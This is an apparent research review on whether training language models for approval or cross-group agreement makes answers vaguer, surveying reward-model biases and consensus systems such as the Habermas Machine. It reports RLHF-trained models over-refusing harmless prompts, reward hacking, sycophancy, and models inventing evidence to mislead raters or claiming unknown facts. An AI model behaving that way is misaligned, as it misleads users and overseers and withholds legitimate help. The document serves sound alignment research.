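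But finding each side's best fact is also a habit. If it raises the reward by 0.05 on 60 of the questions and lowers it by 0.02 on the other 40, where the model gets a fact wrong or has no good match, it is worth 0.022 on average, slightly more than evasion. If the model knows less and succeeds on only 40 questions, the average drops to 0.008, well below the value of evasion. Stronger models may therefore drift less, since they can find good facts for more questions. A strong model may find well-matched answers nearly as easy to reach as empty ones, which bears on premise 4.

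Reinforcement learning can also cause more drift than best-of-n. In the normal-curve example, an optimizer that raised the reward as much as possible for a given KL divergence would lower claim density by 0.2 × √(2 × KL divergence) standard deviations. At a divergence of 50, that is 2 standard deviations, which would take the model from 6 claims per 100 words to 2. Best-of-n would need nearly 10²³ drafts to move that far. Real training would probably drift less at the same divergence, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't raise the reward. The correlation could also strengthen or weaken during training.

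Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a similar tool called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, mainly to find the causes of misaligned traits. Applied to claim density, a tool like this might show whether the drift came from approval itself or from some other part of training, such as a length limit.

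The mix of training questions may matter as well. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes a model more likely to learn to think about the reward itself, because such training strengthens habits that work everywhere more than tricks that work on one question. Applying this to vagueness is again an inference, but training on a wide range of disputes might strengthen evasion, if evasion is the most widely useful habit the model can find, or it might strengthen the habit of matching facts.

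A model could also become vaguer more directly, by working out that its graders like bland answers and writing them on purpose. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this kind of behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They taught versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader liked one thing and some other authority, such as its users, liked another, then tracked which of the two each version tried to please. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect, so the evidence is mixed so far.

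## Whether ordinary approval rewards produce hedging or overconfidence

Training on approval strengthens whatever habits high-scoring answers share, so the direction of any drift depends on those habits. Researchers have studied this most closely for ordinary approval rewards, which are learned from a single pool of raters. These studies didn't group raters by viewpoint, so their results apply to agreement-based rewards only by analogy. Reward models tend to score answers lower for admitting doubt but higher for being vague, so they may most favour answers that say little in a confident tone.

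### The penalty for admitting doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain reply scoring 4.03 would have a 99.7% chance of being preferred to a hedged version of the same reply scoring −1.86.

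The human ratings used to train that reward model showed a much milder tendency. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The many other differences between the answers would dilute any effect of hedging, but the reward model may well have exaggerated the raters' dislike of it. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging without particularly liking emphasis.

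That may be enough to produce overconfidence, because people treat a plain answer as a confident one. In a separate experiment with 25 participants, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence ratings to answers, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it came with a high rating, whether or not the answer was good. Language models also expressed more confidence after training on human preferences than before it.

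Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary training worsens calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, but the results in their table are more mixed. For Llama-3-8B, one of the two language models they trained, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, which brought it closer to the model's stated confidence.

Newer models show the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested, along with four newer ones at or near the top of a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to maths, reasoning and general-knowledge questions. All five models gave wrong answers lower scores with this hedge than without it, although a warning makes a wrong answer less harmful. When the right answer carried the hedge, the models'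 accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the models favoured plain wording on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they had ranked wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Much of the penalty was therefore a response to surface wording, and a developer could remove that response with little loss of accuracy.

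Training data can also make a reward model favor hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a comparison model learned from pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and more hedged. The correlation between extra hedges and extra reward rose from 0.07 to 0.26. If people in opposed groups preferred hedged answers, a reward model could learn that preference too.

Approval rewards may not be the only reason chatbots sound confident. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty in words, also looks for biases in the text and example conversations that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. But Zhou and colleagues found that models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before training on human feedback, and the reverse afterwards.

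Most of these tests concern doubt about a single right answer. Evasive political answers rarely express doubt about the model's own knowledge. They present a policy's effects as uncertain, with wording such as "could" help or "is unclear", so the model still sounds knowledgeable. Reward models may penalize that kind of hedging less.

### Vague answers without hedges

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested vagueness separately from hedging. They defined a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims where it could make a few specific ones. Their example compares two answers that contain no hedges. The specific one says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

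Researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to 100 questions as broad overviews, then to rewrite each overview as a specific answer of roughly the same length. Four reward models scored the vague overview higher about 61% of the time. On more than half of the pairs, the answer they scored higher was not the one most people chose, which is worse than chance. Three general-purpose language models used as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did.

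This is the kind of consistent error that the minimum over groups can't correct if both groups' reward models share it.

The human judgments in this comparison are narrow, though. Three of the study's own authors judged the answers, and the questions were all about research on language processing. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose scientific questions because vagueness is clearly a flaw there, and used experts because ordinary raters might not have understood the answers. Experts who know what an experiment is about are probably less tolerant of vagueness than someone reading about the minimum wage. If ordinary readers like vague political answers more, the reward models' error would be smaller on those questions, but training on readers' actual preferences would also make answers vaguer.

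Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn this preference because vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters penalize them less. They didn't test this explanation, which closely resembles the argument for low-content drift. But they did reduce the bias with further training on 1,000 examples in which the vague answer was labeled worse. The reward models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with people about 23 points less often, while their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

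Together, the penalty for doubt and the bonus for vagueness pull the evasive minimum-wage answer in opposite directions. Its six hedges should lower its score, while its lack of specifics should raise it. An answer could avoid the penalty and keep the bonus by dropping the hedges:

> A $15 minimum wage matters to workers, employers and local communities, and good policy balances the needs of all of them.

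This invented answer has no hedges and no checkable claims. Optimizing against these reward models might well produce similar answers, and claim density would then fall without any rise in hedging. A developer who only counted words like "might" and "could" would miss the change.

### Longer answers with fewer claims per word

Reward models can also encourage padding. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared longer and shorter versions of the same answers, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, but people preferred it only 33.7% of the time.

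Adding words to an answer lowers its claim density if they contain fewer claims per word than the original. The balanced minimum-wage answer makes 6 claims in 74 words, or 8.1 per 100. Adding 40 words of general remarks lowers that to 5.3. Adding 40 words that include one new claim lowers it to 6.1, even though the answer now makes 7 claims. Claim density can therefore fall even when an answer tells people more, so a test for drift should also report the total number of claims.

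Not all newer reward models favour longer answers. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model then scored the correct answer above a wrong one more often. Several newer models did so less often, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

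On a broad benchmark, however, the scores of one of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still had a positive correlation with length, of 0.27. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports a similar correlation of 0.34 for its starting model. Some of this correlation may be justified, because longer answers are often more complete. But a developer can't assume that length has no effect on a recent reward model's scores, or guess whether the model rewards or penalizes longer answers.

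A word limit, like the one Stray and colleagues used, stops an optimizer from padding answers indefinitely. It doesn't prevent vague answers of a given length, and could make them more likely if longer answers would otherwise have been the easiest way to score well.

### Bold claims and weasel words in the same model

The studies so far mostly measured what reward models favour. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on approval and observed what changed. The models acted as assistants in a simulated shop. The assistant had a list of each product's features, some marked as not specified, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and chose the better of two conversations before finding out whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The main training set had 10,000 such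 comparisons.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested the trained models. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In each test, the customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant's information said that the cheapest product had it, lacked it or didn't specify. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

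| Assistant's information | Said the feature was present: before training | After | Said it was unknown: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

After training for satisfaction, the model almost never admitted that it didn't know something. It didn't seem to become more confused about the products, because its answers to direct multiple-choice questions about them changed much less than what it told customers.

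Vague language also became more common. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether responses contained weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) or empty rhetoric (fluent language with no substance). In the shopping test, weasel words rose by 26.8 percentage points and empty rhetoric by 39.8. Claims without evidence and true but misleading statements rose even more, by over 55 points each.

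Overconfidence and hedging can rise together because the model starts using hedges for a different purpose. In one example, a customer asked which televisions had HDR, a picture-quality feature, but the model's information didn't include this. Before training, the model said it wasn't certain. Afterwards, it said that two of the televisions were likely to have HDR and might meet the customer's needs. Both replies contain hedges, so counting them wouldn't show that the model had gone from admitting it didn't know to presenting a guess as information.

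Although the models had trained only on shopping, some of these habits also appeared in their answers about politics. On prompts that asked for political opinions or discussed human rights and conspiracy theories, weasel words rose by about 9.8 points and empty rhetoric by 6.1, while misleading statements and unsupported claims rose by only about 4 points each. The vague habits therefore transferred somewhat more than the bold ones. The transfer fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens habits that are useful across many questions.

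However, the political result depends heavily on the AI judge, whose definition of weasel words includes "might", "could", "some" and "many". The judge could therefore have counted hedges that the evidence warranted. Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 30 scenarios from a separate set of assistant conversations, with ten people rating each kind of language in each scenario. The raters barely agreed about weasel words. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.03, compared with 0.18 for empty rhetoric.

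The judge matched the majority of raters on weasel words 83% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.21. When most responses get the same label, a judge can be right most of the time without telling them apart well. The judge matched the raters in every case where at least 80% of them agreed. In a follow-up study, people agreed with 90% of its verdicts on weasel words, but they had read its reasoning first, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced them.

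The rise in vague political language is therefore suggestive at best, especially in models this small and old. The loss of honest "unknown" answers is better supported. It is much larger, nearly the same in both models, and easier to judge because the researchers knew exactly what information the assistant had.

### Persuasion instead of vagueness

A model can also win approval by becoming more specific and less truthful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). On the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and human raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. On the programming task, raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

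Training raised human approval by 9.4 or 6.0 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points in programming. Correctness hardly changed, but raters got worse at spotting errors. With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, they accepted 70.2% of wrong reading answers, up from 46.7% before training. The raters earned more for correct judgements, and most made more errors after the model was trained, so a few careless people can't explain the result.

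The trained model argued more consistently and used invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly. In one case, both models defended the same wrong answer about open-access journals. The original model argued in general terms, while the trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

Claim density would have risen in that example, so a developer who measured only claim density would have recorded an improvement. Li and colleagues raised the same risk for Community Notes. Someone also has to check whether the claims in a sample are true.

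The model had little room to be vague about its conclusion in the reading task, because it had to choose one of two answers. The experiment therefore shows that persuasion can be an effective exploit, but not that optimization would favor it over vagueness when both are possible, as they are with an open-ended political question.

### When a firm claim pays

A small model with invented numbers helps to explain the different results. Suppose raters give a firm claim a score of 1 if they find nothing wrong with it and 0 if they catch an error, and give an honest admission of doubt 0.6. If the claim is right with probability p, and raters catch a wrong claim with probability q, the firm claim's average score is

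1 − (1 − p) × q.

The claim gets a higher expected reward than the admission of doubt when (1 − p) × q is below 0.4. If the model is guessing between two equally likely possibilities, a firm guess still gets the higher expected reward unless raters catch at least 80% of errors. The simulated shoppers couldn't check the products' features before rating, so q was close to zero and confident guesses were the better-rewarded choice.

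The results differ when rewards depend on better checking. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customers what would happen after the purchase, and then asked for their ratings. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and a measure of how well purchases met customers' needs. With the usual immediate ratings, that measure had fallen below zero, which means the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, their models became more accurate, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

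But if checking gets strict enough, hedging becomes the safer choice. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward for image captions that compares individual claims and penalizes systematic hedging to stop a model from gaming the judge. A caption may contain a few phrases like "possibly" or "might be" without penalty, and longer captions may contain more. Each hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The designers evidently expected that a model would try to avoid firm claims if its claims were scrutinized.

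On disputed political questions, a true claim can still displease people, and checking can't fix that. As with the lone claims discussed earlier, averaging ratings can favour such a claim when the lowest group rating would favour a safer answer, such as a hedge. The overconfidence found with pooled ratings could therefore turn into hedging under a different aggregation rule, even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

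A chatbot trained on ordinary approval rewards can also avoid disagreement by telling each user what they want to hear. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model normally ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A chatbot trained on such scores can make firm but different claims to people on each side of a dispute. An agreement-based reward prevents this because both groups judge the same answer.

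The choice of raters also matters. If Stray and colleagues are right that each side will object to the other's misleading arguments, opposed raters may catch more of the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues' raters missed. But accurate evidence is also less likely to win their approval. Both tendencies make firm claims less rewarding than they were in these experiments, so overconfidence under ordinary approval rewards is a poor reason to expect agreement-based rewards to keep answers specific.

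## Rewards that punish bad statements but not missing ones

Under ordinary approval rewards, a confident guess often scores well because raters seldom notice when it is wrong. If a reward reliably penalizes mistakes but gives little credit for content, saying less becomes the safest way to score well. Developers have used rewards like this to train models for harmlessness and for accuracy. None of these rewards measured agreement, so they are evidence about agreement-based rewards only by analogy. But premise 2 holds in them almost by design, so they are useful for studying what optimization does when content adds little or nothing to the score.

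### Why leaving something out is safe

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common reward for answering questions. A right answer earns a positive amount, say 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed amount λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering beats declining when

p − (1 − p) × λ > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ).

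With λ = 4, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. This may be sensible caution, and the model still has a reason to answer because right answers are rewarded. If they weren't, the expected reward for answering would be −(1 − p) × λ, which is never above zero, so answering could never have a higher expected reward than staying silent.

Some rewards give a whole answer 1 if it contains no faulty statement and 0 otherwise. Suppose each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. An answer with 4 claims then scores 1 about 81% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Every added claim lowers the expected reward, even though nearly all are true.

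A group's disapproval of an unwelcome claim can have the same effect. In the additive model, the offence c acts as the penalty, and the information value v acts as the credit for content.

How easily a model learns to refuse also depends on where it starts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for making them more accurate. One method gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than two-thirds sure. Every run that used the learning rate in the published code, or skipped a preparatory round of fine-tuning, collapsed into refusals. A run with the preparatory round and a different learning rate refused only 0.2% of the time.

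### Harmlessness training

Anthropic's early chatbots are the best-known case. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to language models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Reward models learned from both sets of choices.

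Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the models would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness. One model's harmlessness scores were at the top of the range found in the human comparisons, but its helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

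They thought that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. To use this reply, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, which they expected to be easier to learn than being helpful. Premise 4 applies here too, because the emptiest reply is also the easiest to learn. Since workers always picked the more harmful reply, the ratings showed what to avoid but gave little sign of what a better reply would look like, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

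Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Constitutional AI* that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. For new comparison tests, they told raters to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two replies if both were similarly harmless. By this standard, the model trained on the old human ratings got worse in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which its reward model still rewarded. Its replies kept improving on a separate harmfulness score, for which raters had not been told to penalise evasion.

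The new instructions applied only to the tests. For training, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness ratings with an AI model's judgements, based on a short list of written principles. The resulting models were almost never evasive, but over-trained versions added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

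These models are now four years old, but some newer ones still refuse harmless questions. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless prompts that look risky. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the prompts, and many of the refused prompts were about persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects. Models that refused more harmless prompts were no less likely to comply with harmful ones. The study doesn't show which part of training caused the refusals.

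An experiment on models that answer questions about images comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals, while another also compared the reply with a reference answer. With 2-billion-parameter models, a judge model classified 42.6% of replies as exploiting the first reward and 25.5% as exploiting the second. On ambiguous questions, the models refused more often, and the share of replies exploiting the first reward rose to 48.1%. Disputed political questions might similarly lead to evasion, because it is often unclear which answer would be acceptable. But the first reward directly favoured refusals, which encourages evasion more strongly than a reward that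 only ignores omissions.

OpenAI changed its reward for GPT-5 so that empty replies would no longer score well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.1 scores only 0.1. The researchers compared a model trained with this reward to one trained either to comply fully or to refuse, keeping everything else the same. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the first model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

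Multiplying two groups' approval uses the same arithmetic but lacks the direct credit for content that the helpfulness score provides.

### Rewards for factual precision

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. An answer with 4 correct claims out of 4 has a precision of 100%, and one with 18 out of 20 has 90%. Optimizing for precision alone favors the first answer, although the second gives the reader 14 more correct claims along with 2 wrong ones.

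Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to design a reward without this flaw. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions that call for long answers. Software split each answer into claims and checked them against web searches. With F correct claims out of T, the reward was

The reward is F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

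The λ term rewards detail and the μ term relevance and general quality.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also reverses the result of the example above. The short answer now scores 4/5, or 0.80, and the long one 18/21, or 0.86. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is higher than the current score. After 4 correct claims out of 4, a fifth raises the expected score if it is more than 80% likely to be right. After 18 out of 18, the next claim must be more than about 95% likely to be right. Under plain precision, an uncertain claim can't raise the score of an answer whose claims are all correct.

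The results suggest that this detail matters. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten drafts for each question, using plain precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Some of the fall may have come from the new reasoning format that the drafts followed. Reinforcement learning with the adjusted formula had a different effect:

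| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

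Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone makes answers shorter and less detailed. In this comparison, that reward made answers more detailed but less relevant. The preference figures come from GPT-4o's judgments, which were least favorable when the reward covered precision and detail but not relevance. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Measuring claim density would not have revealed this problem, so a test for drift should also check whether the claims answer the question.

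Amatya and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gains with a tenth of the training steps. On biographies, precision rose by 1.1 points and correct claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9; on general questions, precision rose by 2.8 points and correct claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The run was too short to refute the original result. Another of the five methods cut biographies from 27.6 claims to 0.6 and had the highest precision of any model compared. Its training used short answers, though, so the lack of a penalty for missing content wasn't the only cause of the drop.

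The clearest test is an experiment that changed only the reward. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The strictest reward gave an answer 1 if it had no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. Another measured how much of a checklist the answer covered, where the checklist listed the points a good answer to that question should make. A third combined support, coverage and relevance, weighted 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

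| Model and reward | Claims per answer | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 16.0 | 21% | 0.46 |
| Qwen, support only | 11.7 | 41% | 0.33 |
| Qwen, coverage only | 36.0 | 10% | 0.55 |
| Qwen, combined | 24.9 | 27% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek, before training | 19.4 | 21% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, support only | 8.6 | 51% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, coverage only | 34.5 | 15% | 0.53 |
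| DeepSeek, combined | 17.8 | 38% | 0.46 |

When the reward ignored missing content, the DeepSeek model's answers lost more than half their claims and the Qwen model's lost about a quarter. The losses would probably have been larger if Wang and colleagues hadn't penalized very short answers. They added the penalty because, in early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps.

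This is good evidence that optimization removes content that earns no reward. It is weaker evidence for low-content drift, because Wang and colleagues counted claims per answer, not per 100 words. If the answers lost words in proportion to claims, claim density didn't change. A shortened answer is also easier to recognise than an evasive one, which can be as long as the answer it replaces. Reward models already tend to score vague answers higher, which could make evasive answers more likely when the reward is predicted approval.

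A model can also keep its precision high by making easy claims. *Core* (2024) warned that answers could score well by stating obvious facts or repeating true ones. In a political answer, these would be facts that neither side minds. An answer on the minimum wage could give its current level, the date of the last increase and a list of states with higher minimums. It would have a high claim density and offend nobody, but it would barely address the dispute.

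Answers in these experiments regained content when it was rewarded directly, as with Wang and colleagues' checklists and OpenAI's helpfulness score. Rewarding the number of claims was less reliable because it encouraged irrelevant ones. On a disputed question, however, opposed groups may disagree about what belongs on the checklist.

### Whether opposed raters would notice what is missing

People can notice missing claims, which Wang and colleagues' strictest reward did not measure. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared two replies and could have marked down the emptier one, but they were asked to judge harm. OpenAI's reviewers were asked about helpfulness and more often chose the fuller reply. The wording of the question put to raters therefore matters for an agreement-based reward. Asking people whether an answer is offensive or biased would repeat the mistake in the early harmlessness training.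 Asking whether they approve of it, as Stray and colleagues did, at least lets them object to omissions, and "Missing key points" was a common complaint about Community Notes.

People only notice that something is missing if they know about it, though. Committed supporters of a higher minimum wage would probably notice if an answer left out their side's main arguments, but they are less likely to notice if it left out a recent employment estimate they have never seen. Raters who see one answer at a time also can't spot omissions by comparing answers.

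Suppose each group does notice when an answer omits its own best argument, and lowers its approval by 0.10. In the additive model's harshest example (c = 0.25), the empty answer had beaten a matched pair of claims by 0.50 to 0.45. With the penalty, the empty answer drops to 0.40 in both groups, so the pair wins. But a lone claim still gets only 0.20 from the group it displeases, far below the empty answer, because that group doesn't penalize leaving out the other side's fact. Noticing omissions would therefore protect balanced answers on questions of values, but not an unwelcome fact that has no honest counterpart.

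If both groups strongly objected to omissions, each might want all of its arguments included, and answers might become bloated instead of vague. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found a similar problem with rewards for covering a checklist, which made answers more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, the trained model's answers won 10.6% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for necessary and correct content raised this to 68.0%.

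Checking claims also helps a model less when it is penalized for disapproval than when it is penalized for factual errors. A model that checks its claims can make more of them without being wrong more often, and Chen and colleagues' model gained both precision and detail. But checking a true claim doesn't make people who dislike it more willing to accept it.

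## Systems selected or trained for agreement

Several research systems choose their text by predicting how much people who disagree with each other will like it, so they are the closest thing to a direct test of whether optimizing for agreement makes answers vaguer. One is the consensus writer that Bakker and colleagues built for small groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested its successor, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in the UK. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to merge several Community Notes into one.

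| System | Generator | Predicted for each person | Aggregation rule | Drafts per output | Maximum KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus writer | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), fine-tuned | Agreement | Mean | 16 | 1.84 |
| Habermas Machine | Chinchilla, fine-tuned | Ranking of the drafts | Simulated election | About 32 | 2.50 |
| Supernotes | GPT-4o-mini | Helpfulness rating | Community Notes score | 100 | 3.62 |

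The 32 drafts are an example from *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the Habermas Machine. The last column uses the best-of-n formula, which gives the maximum for any method of picking one draft from n.

All three systems won more approval than the alternatives in their tests. But none of the studies counted claims or hedges, and the pressure toward agreement was modest. In the earlier normal-curve example, even picking the best of 100 drafts removed only about one claim per 100 words. Readers would hardly notice a change that small, so these systems' answers could have become slightly vaguer without anyone remarking on it.

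### Consensus statements for small groups

In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The members then rated the system's statements for agreement and quality, each on a seven-point scale.

Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with the same generator without selection. Selection raised agreement, but less than a third as much as fine-tuning the generator did (regression coefficients of 0.12 and 0.40). The generator was fine-tuned on statements that people had rated at least 6 out of 7 for quality, regardless of agreement. Most of the system's advantage over an ordinary prompted model therefore came from training on quality, and a smaller part came from selecting for agreement.

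Quality ratings also rose with selection. This is some evidence against a drift toward vagueness, since participants would presumably rate empty statements low. But Bakker and colleagues warn that participants may have used the quality scale to express agreement, and the researchers don't know exactly why participants preferred the selected statements.

The researchers also generated some statements without using one or two members' opinions. Those members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did, but rated their quality about the same. A statement vague enough to suit anybody wouldn't produce that gap, so the statements reflected particular people's views. However, the generator had read the included members' opinions, so the gap would probably have existed without selection. Measuring the gap with and without selection would have been a better test of whether selection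 makes statements blander.

One example from Bakker and colleagues suggests how content can get lost. A participant argued that driving faster pollutes more, barely shortens journeys, uses more fuel, spreads rubber particles from tyres and causes more deaths. The other two participants were mostly content with current limits. According to the consensus statement, the limits are appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and people need more education about how speeding affects fuel use and pollution. This reduces the first participant's five checkable claims to two topics for public education. Bakker and colleagues picked the example at random from statements on divisive questions, so it may be typical. But they don't print the 15 rejected drafts, which may have been just as vague.

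### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine adds an election and a round of criticism. Up to five people each write an opinion. One model drafts group statements, another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the Schulze method as an example of such a rule. This method compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. According to the essay, the participants themselves then rank the top four drafts and criticise the winner in writing, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

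This is less demanding than an agreement-based reward. If three people prefer one draft and two prefer another, the first draft wins, however much the other two dislike it. The Habermas Machine can therefore keep a claim that a minority rejects, while a reward based on the minimum score would favour dropping it.

In the main comparison, each of 75 groups also had a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Separately, 155 people who hadn't taken part in the discussions rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. This is the best evidence so far that text selected for agreement can still be informative.

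The study has some weaknesses as a test for drift. Tessler and colleagues give a single estimate for clarity and informativeness together, so clear writing may account for much of it. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer (126 words compared with 105), so they could have made fewer claims per word even if they made more claims in total. Most importantly, the raters compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, not with its own unselected drafts. According to the essay, the simulated election raised endorsement more than any other part of the system, but that doesn't establish how it affected the content.

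In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had originally written. People would be unlikely to say this about a statement with no content, although they had spent only five minutes writing their own opinions.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into numbers, then located it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. Minority opinions, held by 29% of a group on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

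Tessler and colleagues interpret the increase as the machine responding to the minority's criticism. But the weight would also rise if the statements became vaguer. A statement that took neither side would presumably fall about halfway along the line, giving the minority a weight of around 0.5. Moving from 0.29 towards 0.5 could mean adding the minority's arguments or removing the majority's. In a further experiment, people ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their criticisms than when it hadn't. That makes Tessler and colleagues' interpretation more likely, though softer wording could also have satisfied the critics.

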